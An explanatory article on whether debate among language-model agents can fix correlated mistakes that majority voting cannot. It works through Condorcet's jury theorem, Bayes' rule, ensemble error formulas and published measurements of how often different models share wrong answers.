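# Can debate between AI agents correct errors that majority voting cannot? Bayesian aggregation and correlated mistakes

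## What are majority voting, multi-agent debate and correlated errors?

Multi-agent debate combines the answers of several AI language models into one. Each model answers a question alone, then reads the others' answers and answers again, in the hope that the models will catch one another's mistakes. A simpler method is to take a majority vote on the first answers. Both methods make use of the fact that language models are partly random. The same model, asked the same question five times, may give three different answers, and the spread provides information that a single answer doesn't. Voting is good at removing mistakes that the models make separately but bad at removing mistakes they share, and researchers disagree about whether debate does any better.

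### Voting

An agent here is one language model, or one separately sampled copy of a model, that gives its own answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) uses the usual definition of majority voting, in which every agent answers the question without seeing the others' answers, and the most frequent answer wins. When a question has more than two possible answers, the winning answer may have well under half the votes.

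Majority voting, weighted voting and averaging are fixed rules for combining agents' first answers into a group answer, without any communication between the agents. The literature also calls using such rules static aggregation.

### Debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the protocol that most later work copies. In round 1, each agent answers the question alone. In round 2, each agent receives the other agents' responses, including their reasoning, and is told to use them as additional information and give an updated answer. Round 3 repeats this with the round 2 responses, and so on up to a limit the experimenter sets. (Many later papers number the independent answers as round 0.) Choi and colleagues' definition of debate adds a majority vote over the final answers. Under that definition, comparing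 majority voting with debate means comparing a vote taken before the agents exchange responses with a vote taken afterward.

Du and colleagues print a transcript in which two agents work on a school problem. John arm-wrestles 20 people and beats 80% of them, and the agents must find how many people beat him. In round 1, the first agent sets up a proportion wrongly and gets 25, which is more people than John wrestled. The second takes 20% of 20 and gets 4. In round 2, the first agent reads the second's solution, calculates 20 × 0.2 and switches to 4, although its explanation is muddled and at one point criticises the solution it is about to adopt. The second agent stays at 4, and neither answer changes in round 3.

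Debate can also lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. In another transcript, the agents work on a problem in which Courtney reports a concert audience of 48 and Kelly says this overstates the true number by 20%. The true number is 40, because 40 plus 20% of 40 is 48. One agent gets 40 at first, but the other subtracts 20% from 48 and gets 38.4. After reading each other's responses, both calculate 38.4, and they finally agree on 38.

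Du and colleagues ran their main experiments with three agents and two rounds, using a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They compared debate with a single agent, a single agent that criticised and revised its own answer ("reflection"), and a majority vote over several agents. On one hundred arithmetic expressions, the single agent scored 67.0%, reflection 72.1%, the vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. On one hundred grade-school word problems, the scores in the same order were 77%, 75%, 81% and 85%. Debate beat the vote by 12.8 points in arithmetic. Its lead in the word problems was four points, about the size of the error margin on either score. Debate also used at least twice as many model responses as the vote, since every agent answered at least twice. Du and colleagues left the vote out of the paper's three factual tasks, saying that individual responses were hard to compare, though one task was a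 multiple-choice exam.

These were results for a 2023 model, and later tests have been less favourable. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, found that five debate methods did not consistently beat simpler single-agent strategies across nine benchmarks. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found only a small gain from debate over the initial vote.

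In their 2023 paper, Du and colleagues also found cases in which debate reached the right answer even though every agent began with a wrong one. In one, about a file download that restarts from the beginning, ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT gave the correct answer, 160. A vote between 120 and 100 could not have produced 160. But the two agents had made different mistakes. When many copies of a model all gave the same answer, Du and colleagues reported that it was very difficult to persuade any one of them to change it.

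### Why independent mistakes cancel

The mathematical case for majority voting goes back to the jury theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two premises for a group choosing between two options. First, each voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half. Second, voters are right or wrong independently, so learning whether one voter is right gives no information about whether another is. If both premises hold, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

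Take five voters who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168

The sum is about 0.84. The group is right more often than each voter because when one or two voters are wrong, the rest outvote them. With eleven such voters, the majority is right 92% of the time. But voting makes a group less accurate than its members if they are usually wrong. Five independent voters who are each right 40% of the time reach the right majority only about 32% of the time.

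Language models often face questions with more than two possible answers, where the requirement is weaker. The encyclopedia entry reports a result by List and Goodin (2001) that when the most frequent answer wins, each voter need only be more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. An agent that chooses the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time is therefore a useful voter.

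### When mistakes coincide

Independence is the premise most likely to fail. Suppose five agents each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right on about 84 questions. If all five equally accurate agents instead fail on the same 30 questions, the majority will be right on 70, the same as any one agent, and adding a hundred more agents that fail on those questions would not help.

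Errors are correlated when they fall on the same questions more often than independent mistakes would. Real groups usually lie between the two extremes above. Formulas can convert a correlated group into an equivalent, smaller number of independent voters.

Agents who never communicate can still make correlated mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that assuming otherwise confuses two kinds of independence. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but it doesn't remove causes that affect them all. For example, jurors may hear the same lying witness, and scientists may learn the same flawed method. Copies of one language model share the same training and differ only in the randomness of each answer, so if training left the model with a false belief, every copy starts with it.

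Suppose five agents answer the concert question, and two get 40. If the other three make unrelated mistakes and give three different numbers, 40 wins with two votes. If all three take 20% off 48, 38.4 wins by three votes to two. This second case is an example of a shared misconception, a wrong belief held by many agents that leads them to the same wrong answer. Adding more agents from the same source would make the wrong result more certain, because on a question like this each of them is more likely to give 38.4 than 40. A vote at the end of a debate can fail in the same way. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) studies debates in which the closing vote overrides a minority that holds the correct answer.

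### Bayes' rule and conditional independence

The argument that debate can do better treats a peer's response as evidence. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) presents it in several forms, and the one in terms of odds is the easiest to use by hand. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is:

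new odds of H = old odds of H × P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)

The prior is the belief before the evidence, and the posterior is the belief after it. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence under a hypothesis, and the fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the belief.

Suppose an agent working on the concert question gives the correct answer, 40, a probability of 25%. It then reads a response that divides 48 by 1.2, gets 40, and checks the result by adding 20% back. The agent would expect to read such a response with probability 0.6 if 40 is correct and 0.1 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, which raises the odds of 40 from 1/3 to 2 and its probability from 25% to about 67%.

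Now a second peer sends a response of the same kind. If it is new evidence, the agent can multiply its odds by 6 again, to 12, which is a probability of about 92%. If the second peer merely copied the first, its response was certain to match whether or not 40 is correct, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent should stay at 67%.

The condition that permits the second multiplication is conditional independence. Two agents' answers are conditionally independent, given some fact, if once that fact is fixed, one answer tells nothing more about the other. In symbols, where A and B are the two answers and F is the fact:

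P(A and B given F) = P(A given F) × P(B given F)

This condition differs from plain independence, and neither implies the other. Two good agents will often agree because both tend to be right, so their answers are not independent. Their answers may still be independent given the correct answer, if the correct answer is the only common influence on them.

Whether agents' answers are conditionally independent depends on which facts one fixes. Suppose two agents both habitually take the percentage off the larger number. Even given that the correct answer is 40, hearing 38.4 from one makes 38.4 more likely from the other, so conditional independence fails. It may hold again if one also fixes how the agents read the question, that is, whether they take "20%" to mean 20% of the true audience or 20% of the reported one. Some models of debate use roughly this approach, in which the unobserved reading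 of the question is called a latent concept and agents' answers are assumed to be independent once it is fixed.

The encyclopedia entry on jury theorems describes a tension between independence and competence. Holding more of the common causes fixed makes it more plausible that the voters' remaining mistakes are independent, as Condorcet's second premise requires. But some of the situations this singles out will be misleading, such as a question that nearly everyone misreads. In those, voters are wrong more often than right, which violates his first premise.

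### The claim in dispute

Writers on human juries and committees have long had opposing intuitions about discussion before a vote: it gives people more sources in common, which makes their judgments less independent, but it also gives each person more information, which should make each judgment better. The encyclopedia entry conjectures that discussion usually improves judgment, but acknowledges that groups sometimes pass on misleading evidence or follow a bad leader.

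In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) study debate among language models that grade other models' work. They argue that if an agent updates on its peers' responses by Bayes' rule, it will shift its belief toward the right reading of the task. They say this corrects individual errors and mitigates the correlated errors found in static aggregation, such as majority voting. They also offer a formal proof that debate is more accurate than the initial majority vote.

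Other published models give different answers. In Choi and colleagues' model, agents also update by Bayes' rule, but debate does not, on average, raise an agent's belief in the correct answer. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, show that when agents have similar abilities or give similar responses, debate can converge to the majority's initial opinion.

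## How much error can a vote remove when the voters share mistakes?

Hu and colleagues' case for debate draws on the theory of ensembles, which are groups of classifiers that give one joint output. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. Kagan Tumer and Joydeep Ghosh developed much of this theory in the 1990s, for neural networks much smaller than today's. In *Analysis of Decision Boundaries in Linearly Combined Neural Classifiers* (1996), they calculated how much averaging the outputs of several classifiers reduces error. *Error Correlation and Error Reduction in Ensemble Classifiers* (1996) covers classifiers that make similar mistakes. The full derivation is in a 1999 book chapter, *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*.

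### How a wrong estimate becomes a wrong answer

Suppose a program must decide from one blood measurement whether a patient is ill. The true probability of illness rises with the measurement and passes one half at 50, so the best possible rule labels everyone above 50 as ill. This rule still makes mistakes, because some people below 50 are ill and some above it are healthy. Statisticians call the rate of these unavoidable mistakes the Bayes error, and averaging classifiers can't reduce it.

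A trained classifier has only estimates of the true probabilities. For each class,

output = true probability + bias + noise

The bias is an error in one direction that stays the same in every training run. The noise changes from run to run and averages to zero.

These errors do harm by moving the boundary, the point at which the classifier switches from one label to the other. Suppose it switches at 53 instead of 50. Patients between 50 and 53 are more likely to be ill than healthy, but the classifier labels them healthy. Tumer and Ghosh treat the true probabilities as straight lines near the ideal boundary, which gives a simple formula for the shift b:

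b = (error for "healthy" − error for "ill") / s

Here s is the rate at which the two true probabilities move apart as the measurement changes.

A wrong label costs little close to 50, where the two probabilities are nearly equal, and more further out. The gap between them grows from zero at 50 to s × b at the misplaced boundary. The added error is therefore the area of a triangle with base b and height s × b, which is ½sb². A shift of 6 does four times as much damage as a shift of 3. Over many training runs, the expected added error is proportional to the mean squared shift:

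added error = (s/2) × (σ² + β²)

The variance σ² measures how widely the noise scatters the boundary between runs. The average shift β comes from the bias.

### What averaging removes

Now average the outputs of N classifiers and place the boundary where the averaged estimates cross. If the classifiers' noise is independent, the variance of the shift falls to σ²/N. If it is correlated, the variance falls by less. Write δ for the average correlation between two classifiers' noise, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Tumer and Ghosh find that

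added error after averaging = (s/2) × (σ² × [1 + δ(N−1)]/N + β²/z²)

Averaging shrinks the bias by a factor of z. When some classifiers are biased in opposite directions, their biases partly cancel and z is greater than 1. If all of them have the same bias, z is 1 and the bias term is unchanged, however large N is.

Suppose the noise variance is 4 and every classifier has a bias that moves the boundary by 1, so that one classifier has a mean squared shift of 4 + 1 = 5. Averaging five classifiers with independent noise reduces this to 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. If δ is 0.5, averaging five reduces it only to 3.4, and adding more classifiers brings it closer to a limit of 2 + 1 = 3. Averaging can therefore remove at most 40% of the added error when δ is 0.5, compared with 80% when the noise is independent.

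Voting cannot fully remove correlated noise or shared bias. With correlated noise, the classifiers on a given run share part of their random error, perhaps because they learned from the same unrepresentative sample. That error would change with a new sample, whereas a shared bias would persist. *Diversity Creation Methods* (Brown, Wyatt and colleagues, 2004) illustrates shared bias with neural networks that estimate the sine of 2, which is about 0.909. If the networks overestimate on average, averaging more of them gives an increasingly precise estimate of a value that is too high.

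Tumer and Ghosh found in practice that combining networks made up for overtraining, in which a network fits random quirks in its training data, but made up for undertraining only when it was very mild. This agrees with their formula, since overtraining mostly adds noise and undertraining mostly leaves bias.

They also trained networks to tell four underwater objects apart by sonar. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same measurements, had error correlations between 0.77 and 0.89. In the most correlated case, averaging seven networks lowered the error rate on the test signals from 7.47% to 7.11%, a reduction of about 5%. With δ = 0.89 and N = 7, the formula gives a reduction of about 9% in the added error, but the measured rate also includes Bayes error, which averaging cannot reduce.

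The results were much better when the networks worked from two different sets of measurements taken from the same signals. Networks of the same design then had error correlations of −0.06 or −0.21, depending on the design. For one design, the networks had error rates of 6.79% on one set and 10.94% on the other. Averaging seven networks drawn from both sets cut the error rate to 3.42%, compared with 5.97% for seven networks that all used the better set. The different information helped even though half of it came from weaker networks. Several copies of a language model that read the same question are closer to networks that share one set of measurements.

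### From averages to votes

A vote counts answers instead of averaging probabilities, but similar algebra applies. Score each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let p be the probability that an agent is right, and let ρ be the correlation between two agents' scores. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the variance of the share of agents who are right. Each of the N agents contributes p(1−p). Each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs contributes ρp(1−p). Adding these up and dividing by N² gives

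variance = p(1−p) × [1 + (N−1)ρ]/N

N independent agents would have a variance of p(1−p)/N. The effective number of voters is the number of independent agents that would give the same variance as the correlated group:

effective number = N / [1 + (N−1)ρ]

For five agents with ρ = 0.5, this is 5/3, or 1.67. Adding agents raises the number, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studies panels of language models that act as judges, proves that it can never exceed 1/ρ when ρ is positive. The ceiling is already close with fairly small groups:

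| Correlation ρ | 5 agents | 20 agents | 100 agents | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 6.90 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | 2.99 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Values of this size occur in practice. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models with a correlation of about 0.52 were equivalent to roughly 1.6 independent ones. But that correlation is between the models' labels, so some of it comes from packages that all five labelled correctly.

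*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same variance formula and points out that the variance approaches ρp(1−p), not zero, as the group grows. The paper attributes this to a hidden variable that is on for some questions and off for others. When it is on, every agent becomes much more likely to give one particular wrong answer.

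### Trap questions

To see how a shared misconception affects a vote, suppose each question on a test has two possible answers. On 80% of the questions, each agent is right with probability 0.9. The other 20% are trap questions, on which the misconception lowers that probability to 0.2. On average, a single agent gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of the questions right.

The correlation depends on how much the agents' accuracy varies between questions. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives the relation: ρ is the variance of accuracy across cases, divided by p(1−p). Here the variance is 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.76)² + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.76)² = 0.0784, and p(1−p) is 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.1824, so ρ is about 0.43. The binomial calculation from Condorcet's theorem, done separately for each kind of question, gives the accuracy of the vote:

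| Agents | Right on ordinary questions | Right on trap questions | Right overall | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 20.0% | 76.00% | 1 |
| 3 | 97.2% | 10.4% | 79.84% | 1.61 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 5.8% | 80.47% | 1.84 |
| 7 | 99.7% | 3.3% | 80.45% | 1.96 |
| 11 | 99.97% | 1.2% | 80.21% | 2.08 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80.00% | 2.33 |

If five agents were each right 76% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. Because these five share mistakes, their vote is right about 80.5% of the time, and adding more agents makes it slightly less accurate.

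A single agent's 24% error rate consists of 8 percentage points from ordinary questions and 16 from traps. Voting removes almost all of the 8 points, and five agents are enough to remove most of them. But voting raises the 16 points toward 20, because the majority is wrong on traps more often than its individual members are. Once the ordinary mistakes are nearly gone, adding agents mainly makes the group more likely to fail on the traps.

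Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) analysed this two-part model in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* and found the same rise and fall in real votes. They asked GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions from several datasets, including high-school physics, and took a majority vote over repeated answers. On some datasets, accuracy rose and then fell as they added answers. Among the physics questions, more votes helped on the easy ones and hurt on the hard ones. GPT-3.5 is an old model and newer ones will make different mistakes, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the model. Chen and colleagues also derived a formula for the best number of votes, which gives about 5.8 for the example above, close to the peak at five in the table.

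When a question has more than two options, Chen and colleagues call it hard if agents are more likely to give some particular wrong answer than the right one. A question is therefore a trap only if the agents converge on the same wrong answer.

In this example, the agents' answers to any one question are independent, and their shared misconception appears only as a bias. Across the whole test, the same misconception makes their answers correlated, because seeing one agent fail makes it more likely that the question is a trap. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, make a related argument about courts. Condorcet's independence premise requires that the truth be the latest common cause of the jurors' votes, but that cause is usually the evidence they all saw.

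Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced Condorcet's premises with more realistic ones and proved that large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. This result is more modest than Condorcet's, but it still needs premises that rule out the trap example, in which a large crowd does slightly worse than a group of five.

### Why the effective number can mislead

In the table above, the effective number of voters keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall. The effective number measures how much the share of correct votes varies, while the outcome of a vote depends on whether that share is above one half.

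*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) explicitly approximates a correlated group as a smaller independent one, by fitting a bell curve with the right variance. For the trap example, this gives 79.5% with five agents and 82.3% with an unlimited number. The exact figures are 80.5% and 80.0%. The approximation is only a couple of points off, but it wrongly predicts that a bigger group does better than a group of five.

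The bell-curve approximation can have a larger error when agents copy a common answer. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers agents who, with some probability, all copy a single answer and otherwise answer independently. Suppose they copy half the time and each answer is right 70% of the time. The correlation between agents' answers is then 0.5, so the effective number of voters can't exceed 2. But when the agents answer independently, the majority of a very large group is almost always right, and when they copy, it is right 70% of the time. The majority is therefore right about 85% of the time overall, while the approximation gives 73%.

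The share of questions on which the agents are more often wrong than right limits how accurate a very large vote can be. Aksu proves that a majority vote with unlimited voters still has some error exactly when shared causes can push the agents' accuracy below one half. Correlation alone doesn't create this limit. Suppose agents are always right on half of the questions and right 55% of the time on the rest. The correlation is 0.29 and the effective number of voters can't exceed 3.4, yet a large enough vote gets every question right because 55% is still a majority.

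In other models, any positive correlation does produce a floor. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), an underlying score determines whether each agent is right. Part of that score is common to all agents and follows a bell curve, which has no lower limit, so on some questions the common part is low enough to make most agents wrong. If agents are right 70% of the time and their underlying scores have a correlation of 0.5, a vote among an unlimited number of agents is still wrong on about 23% of questions. Predicting how much a vote will gain therefore requires knowing how accuracy varies from question to question, which ρ alone doesn't determine.

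### What the theory leaves open

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, criticised the assumptions in Tumer and Ghosh's derivation. The derivation assumes that a classifier's errors on different classes are independent. These errors can't be independent, because the classifier's probabilities must add up to one. If the only classes are illness and health, a classifier that puts illness five points too high must put health five points too low. The derivation also assumes that one classifier's error on one class is independent of another classifier's error on a different class. Kuncheva and Whitaker wrote that there was no information on whether breaking these assumptions would matter much.

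The damage is probably limited, because the factor [1 + δ(N−1)]/N applies to the average of any N quantities with equal variances, including the boundary shifts if δ is measured on them. The derivation also needs small shifts and, as Brown and colleagues note, assumes that all the classifiers have the same error variance. These simplifications are harder to repair.

Tumer and Ghosh averaged probabilities, but a vote treats answers as labels with no order, so 38.4 is no closer to 40 than 25 is. Brown and colleagues wrote in 2004 that the formula that splits the error of an average into bias, variance and covariance had no clear counterpart for right-or-wrong scoring. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) proved exact formulas of this kind for many ways of measuring error. Right-or-wrong scoring has no such additive formula, so they measured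 the effect of diversity in another way and found that it depends on the distribution of the labels.

In an example from Kuncheva and Whitaker, a majority vote of three classifiers is less accurate than any one of them, even though the average correlation between them is slightly negative, at −0.065. Each classifier gets 18 of 30 cases right, or 60%. By the formula, they are equivalent to about 3.4 independent voters, and three independent voters with the same accuracy would be right 65% of the time. The majority is right on only 17 cases, or 57%, because too many of the correct votes make no difference to the result. On 13 cases exactly one classifier is right and is outvoted, and on another seven all three are right when two would have been enough.

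They also looked for a link in real data, building 14,700 teams of three classifiers to diagnose breast tumours, with each member of a team given different measurements. The rank correlation between ρ and the majority vote's gain over the team's best member was only −0.21. More diverse teams tended to gain more, but the tendency was too weak to predict which teams would do well. The gains were also small, which makes a link harder to detect.

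The analysis above takes the voters' answers as given. Some fixed rules give less weight to voters that tend to err together, but among interchangeable copies of one model there is no reason to favour one over another. Debate changes the answers, and the formulas have no term for an agent that changes its mind after reading another's reasoning. One can apply them to the final answers, but the result is little help in judging whether the debate was worthwhile. If a debate ends with all agents agreeing on every question, ρ is 1 and the effective number of voters is 1, whether they agree mostly on right answers or mostly on wrong ones.

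In the trap example, debate could raise a large vote's accuracy above 80% only by making agents right more than half the time on at least some of the trap questions, where they start at 20%. It would also have to avoid an offsetting loss on the ordinary questions, where voting already works. Nothing in Tumer and Ghosh's analysis, or in the later work on votes, implies that agents would improve in this way by reading one another's answers.

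## How often do language models make the same mistake?

Researchers have measured shared mistakes in several hundred language models in two ways, by comparing answers that the models gave alone. The first measure is how often two models get the same questions wrong. Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about 9 questions. If both are wrong on 20, the correlation ρ between their scores on each question is about 0.52. The second measure is how often the two models give the same wrong answer on those 20 questions. A majority vote is most likely to fail when both measures are high.

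### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of the second kind from two leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by test score. The leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford University's Helm had the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions.

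When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on Helm, averaged over all pairs. If they had picked at random among the wrong options, they would have matched 12.7% of the time on Hugging Face and 33% on Helm. The Hugging Face rate is lower because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than they would have by random choice. One model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

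In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and found that every pair gave the same wrong answer more often than would be expected by chance.

Random choice is a low baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose that on every question one wrong option attracts 70% of all mistakes and the other two attract 20% and 10%. When two models that err independently are both wrong, they would then choose the same wrong option 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time. That is not far below the 60% on Helm, so the Helm figure does not prove that the models have much in common beyond the questions they face. For a majority vote, though, it hardly matters whether models share mistakes because of their training or because of the question's wording.

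### More accurate models are more alike

Kim and colleagues then looked for features of a pair of models that predict how often their wrong answers match. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture by about 8, and wrong answers also matched more often between models of similar size. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. By their fitted equation, the wrong answers of two Helm models from different companies match 60% of the time if both models have average accuracy, 74% if both are one standard deviation above average, and 52% if both are one below.

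Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look similar even if they have nothing in common. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

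The similarity measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of the probability a model gives to each option. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those in its group from other developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

One possible explanation is that good models get the easy questions right, so the ones they still miss include more that are misleading or have a wrong answer key. Bradley found seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. Six of these turned out to have a faulty key or more than one correct option. But this selection effect probably isn't the whole explanation, since Goel and colleagues found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions.

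The trend also appears in much newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges picking the better response in each of 400 pairs. They were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight models were right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20. A majority vote of three independent judges with 92% accuracy would be right about 98% of the time, but the vote of these three judges was right only 93.3% of the time. On 300 pairs about safety, they averaged 71% and their vote got 68%. The estimates are rough, because a judge that is right on 92% of 400 pairs makes only about 32 mistakes.

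### Repeated samples from one model

The simplest way to form a group is to ask one model the same question many times. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much this helps on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They asked 15 open-weight models 529 such questions, collected about 350 answers per model to each question, and measured errors in powers of ten.

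The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models. Thirty samples from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent samples under the formula for the effective number of voters. For the median model, averaging thirty answers reduced the error by 1.7% compared with a single answer. The reduction would have been at least 74% if the answers had been independent and centred on the truth.

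On each question, samples from one model varied independently around the model's average answer. Their errors were correlated because that average was usually far from the truth, as in the trap questions above.

Making the samples more varied didn't help much either. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.4 to 1.0, the spread of answers within a team roughly quadrupled. But the answers still centered on the same wrong value, and the team's error changed by about 1% at most.

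Repeated sampling can do better when a model's answers vary widely compared with its average error. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, one model's error fell by 21.7% with a team of thirty. Fortuna and Bertalanič also used fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples on reasoning problems.

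Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, compared sampling one model repeatedly with combining different models. Three models that can read images estimated people's weights, objects' weights and product prices from photographs, with 100 items per task. On the two weight tasks, the researchers sampled each model 15 times at each of five temperatures. This was not significantly better than asking each model once at temperature 0, where its output is nearly fixed. Most of the gain came from taking the median of the three models' estimates.

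An example from the study suggests why. Two of the models tended to underestimate people's weights and the third tended to overestimate them, so their biases partly cancelled. Repeated samples of one model cannot cancel its bias in this way. The median of the three models beat 68% of individual guesses on average, which is a fairly modest result because the median of three guesses is never the worst of them. On some tasks, a single model did better than the median.

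### One model with different personas

A persona is an instruction to play a role, which changes what a model attends to but not what it learned in training. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had GPT-5.5 Chat judge whether a piece of evidence supported a claim, using three personas: an advocate, a sceptic and a domain expert. Over six datasets, the advocate's errors had a correlation of 0.86 with the domain expert's and 0.52 with the sceptic's. The correlation between the advocate and the sceptic ranged from 0.29 on one dataset to 0.98 on another. The personas also read one another's arguments, so discussion may have raised these correlations.

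Other results on personas are mixed. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) compared two sets of personas. The set with more distinct wording had a 19% lower error correlation, but its members were also less accurate, and the two sets' votes scored about the same, at 75.3% and 76.0%. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) held the pool of models fixed and varied only the personas, which improved the vote by 0.8 to 6.3 points on grade-school mathematics and science questions.

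Different instructions seem to help most when they give the agents different jobs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that twelve prompts, each aimed at a different aspect of a proof's correctness, beat the best single prompt repeated twelve times. But in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), telling samples of one model to try different strategies, such as working backwards, did not improve the vote in competition mathematics. A proof can fail in many places, so checkers with different tasks can find different faults. In a competition problem, all the agents have to find the same answer, and suggesting a strategy does little to help a model that lacks the necessary idea.

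### Different models

Different models usually share fewer errors than copies of one model, but the size of the difference varies a great deal:

| Source and task | Same model, sampled again | Different models, same family or provider | Different families or providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, Fermi problems | 0.91 | 0.59 (all different models) | 0.59 (all different models) |
| *LLMs as a Jury*, reasoning problems | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
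| *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, exam questions | not measured | 0.7–0.8 | 0.4–0.5 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, frontier judges | not measured | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The rows cannot be compared directly, because the tasks and models differ and Fermi errors are distances rather than right-or-wrong scores. Within a row, pairing models from different families sometimes lowers the correlation considerably and sometimes not at all. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model from Google and a large Qwen model from Alibaba had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

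Differences in ability can reduce the correlation between models' mistakes more than differences in developer do. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the correlation between the errors of a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges roughly doubled the effective number of voters, from 1.88 to 3.83, and raised the vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a vote among only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%, even though their errors were more correlated. The weaker judges were more independent largely because they made mistakes that the stronger ones did not.

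Even large and varied panels can fail to beat their best member. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority opinion of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these cases, the models wrongly saw a contradiction. The models' vote scored 72.0% and the best single model 71.8%. On a second dataset, the vote scored 77.7% and the best model 84.2%.

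Kohli estimated that nine independent models with the same error rates would score about 94%. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item, explained only 6.8% of the shortfall from that score. Some items may still mislead language models even though people agree about them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this doesn't show that the group could reliably answer them, because 15 models guessing at random on four-option questions would include a correct guess about 98.7% of the time.

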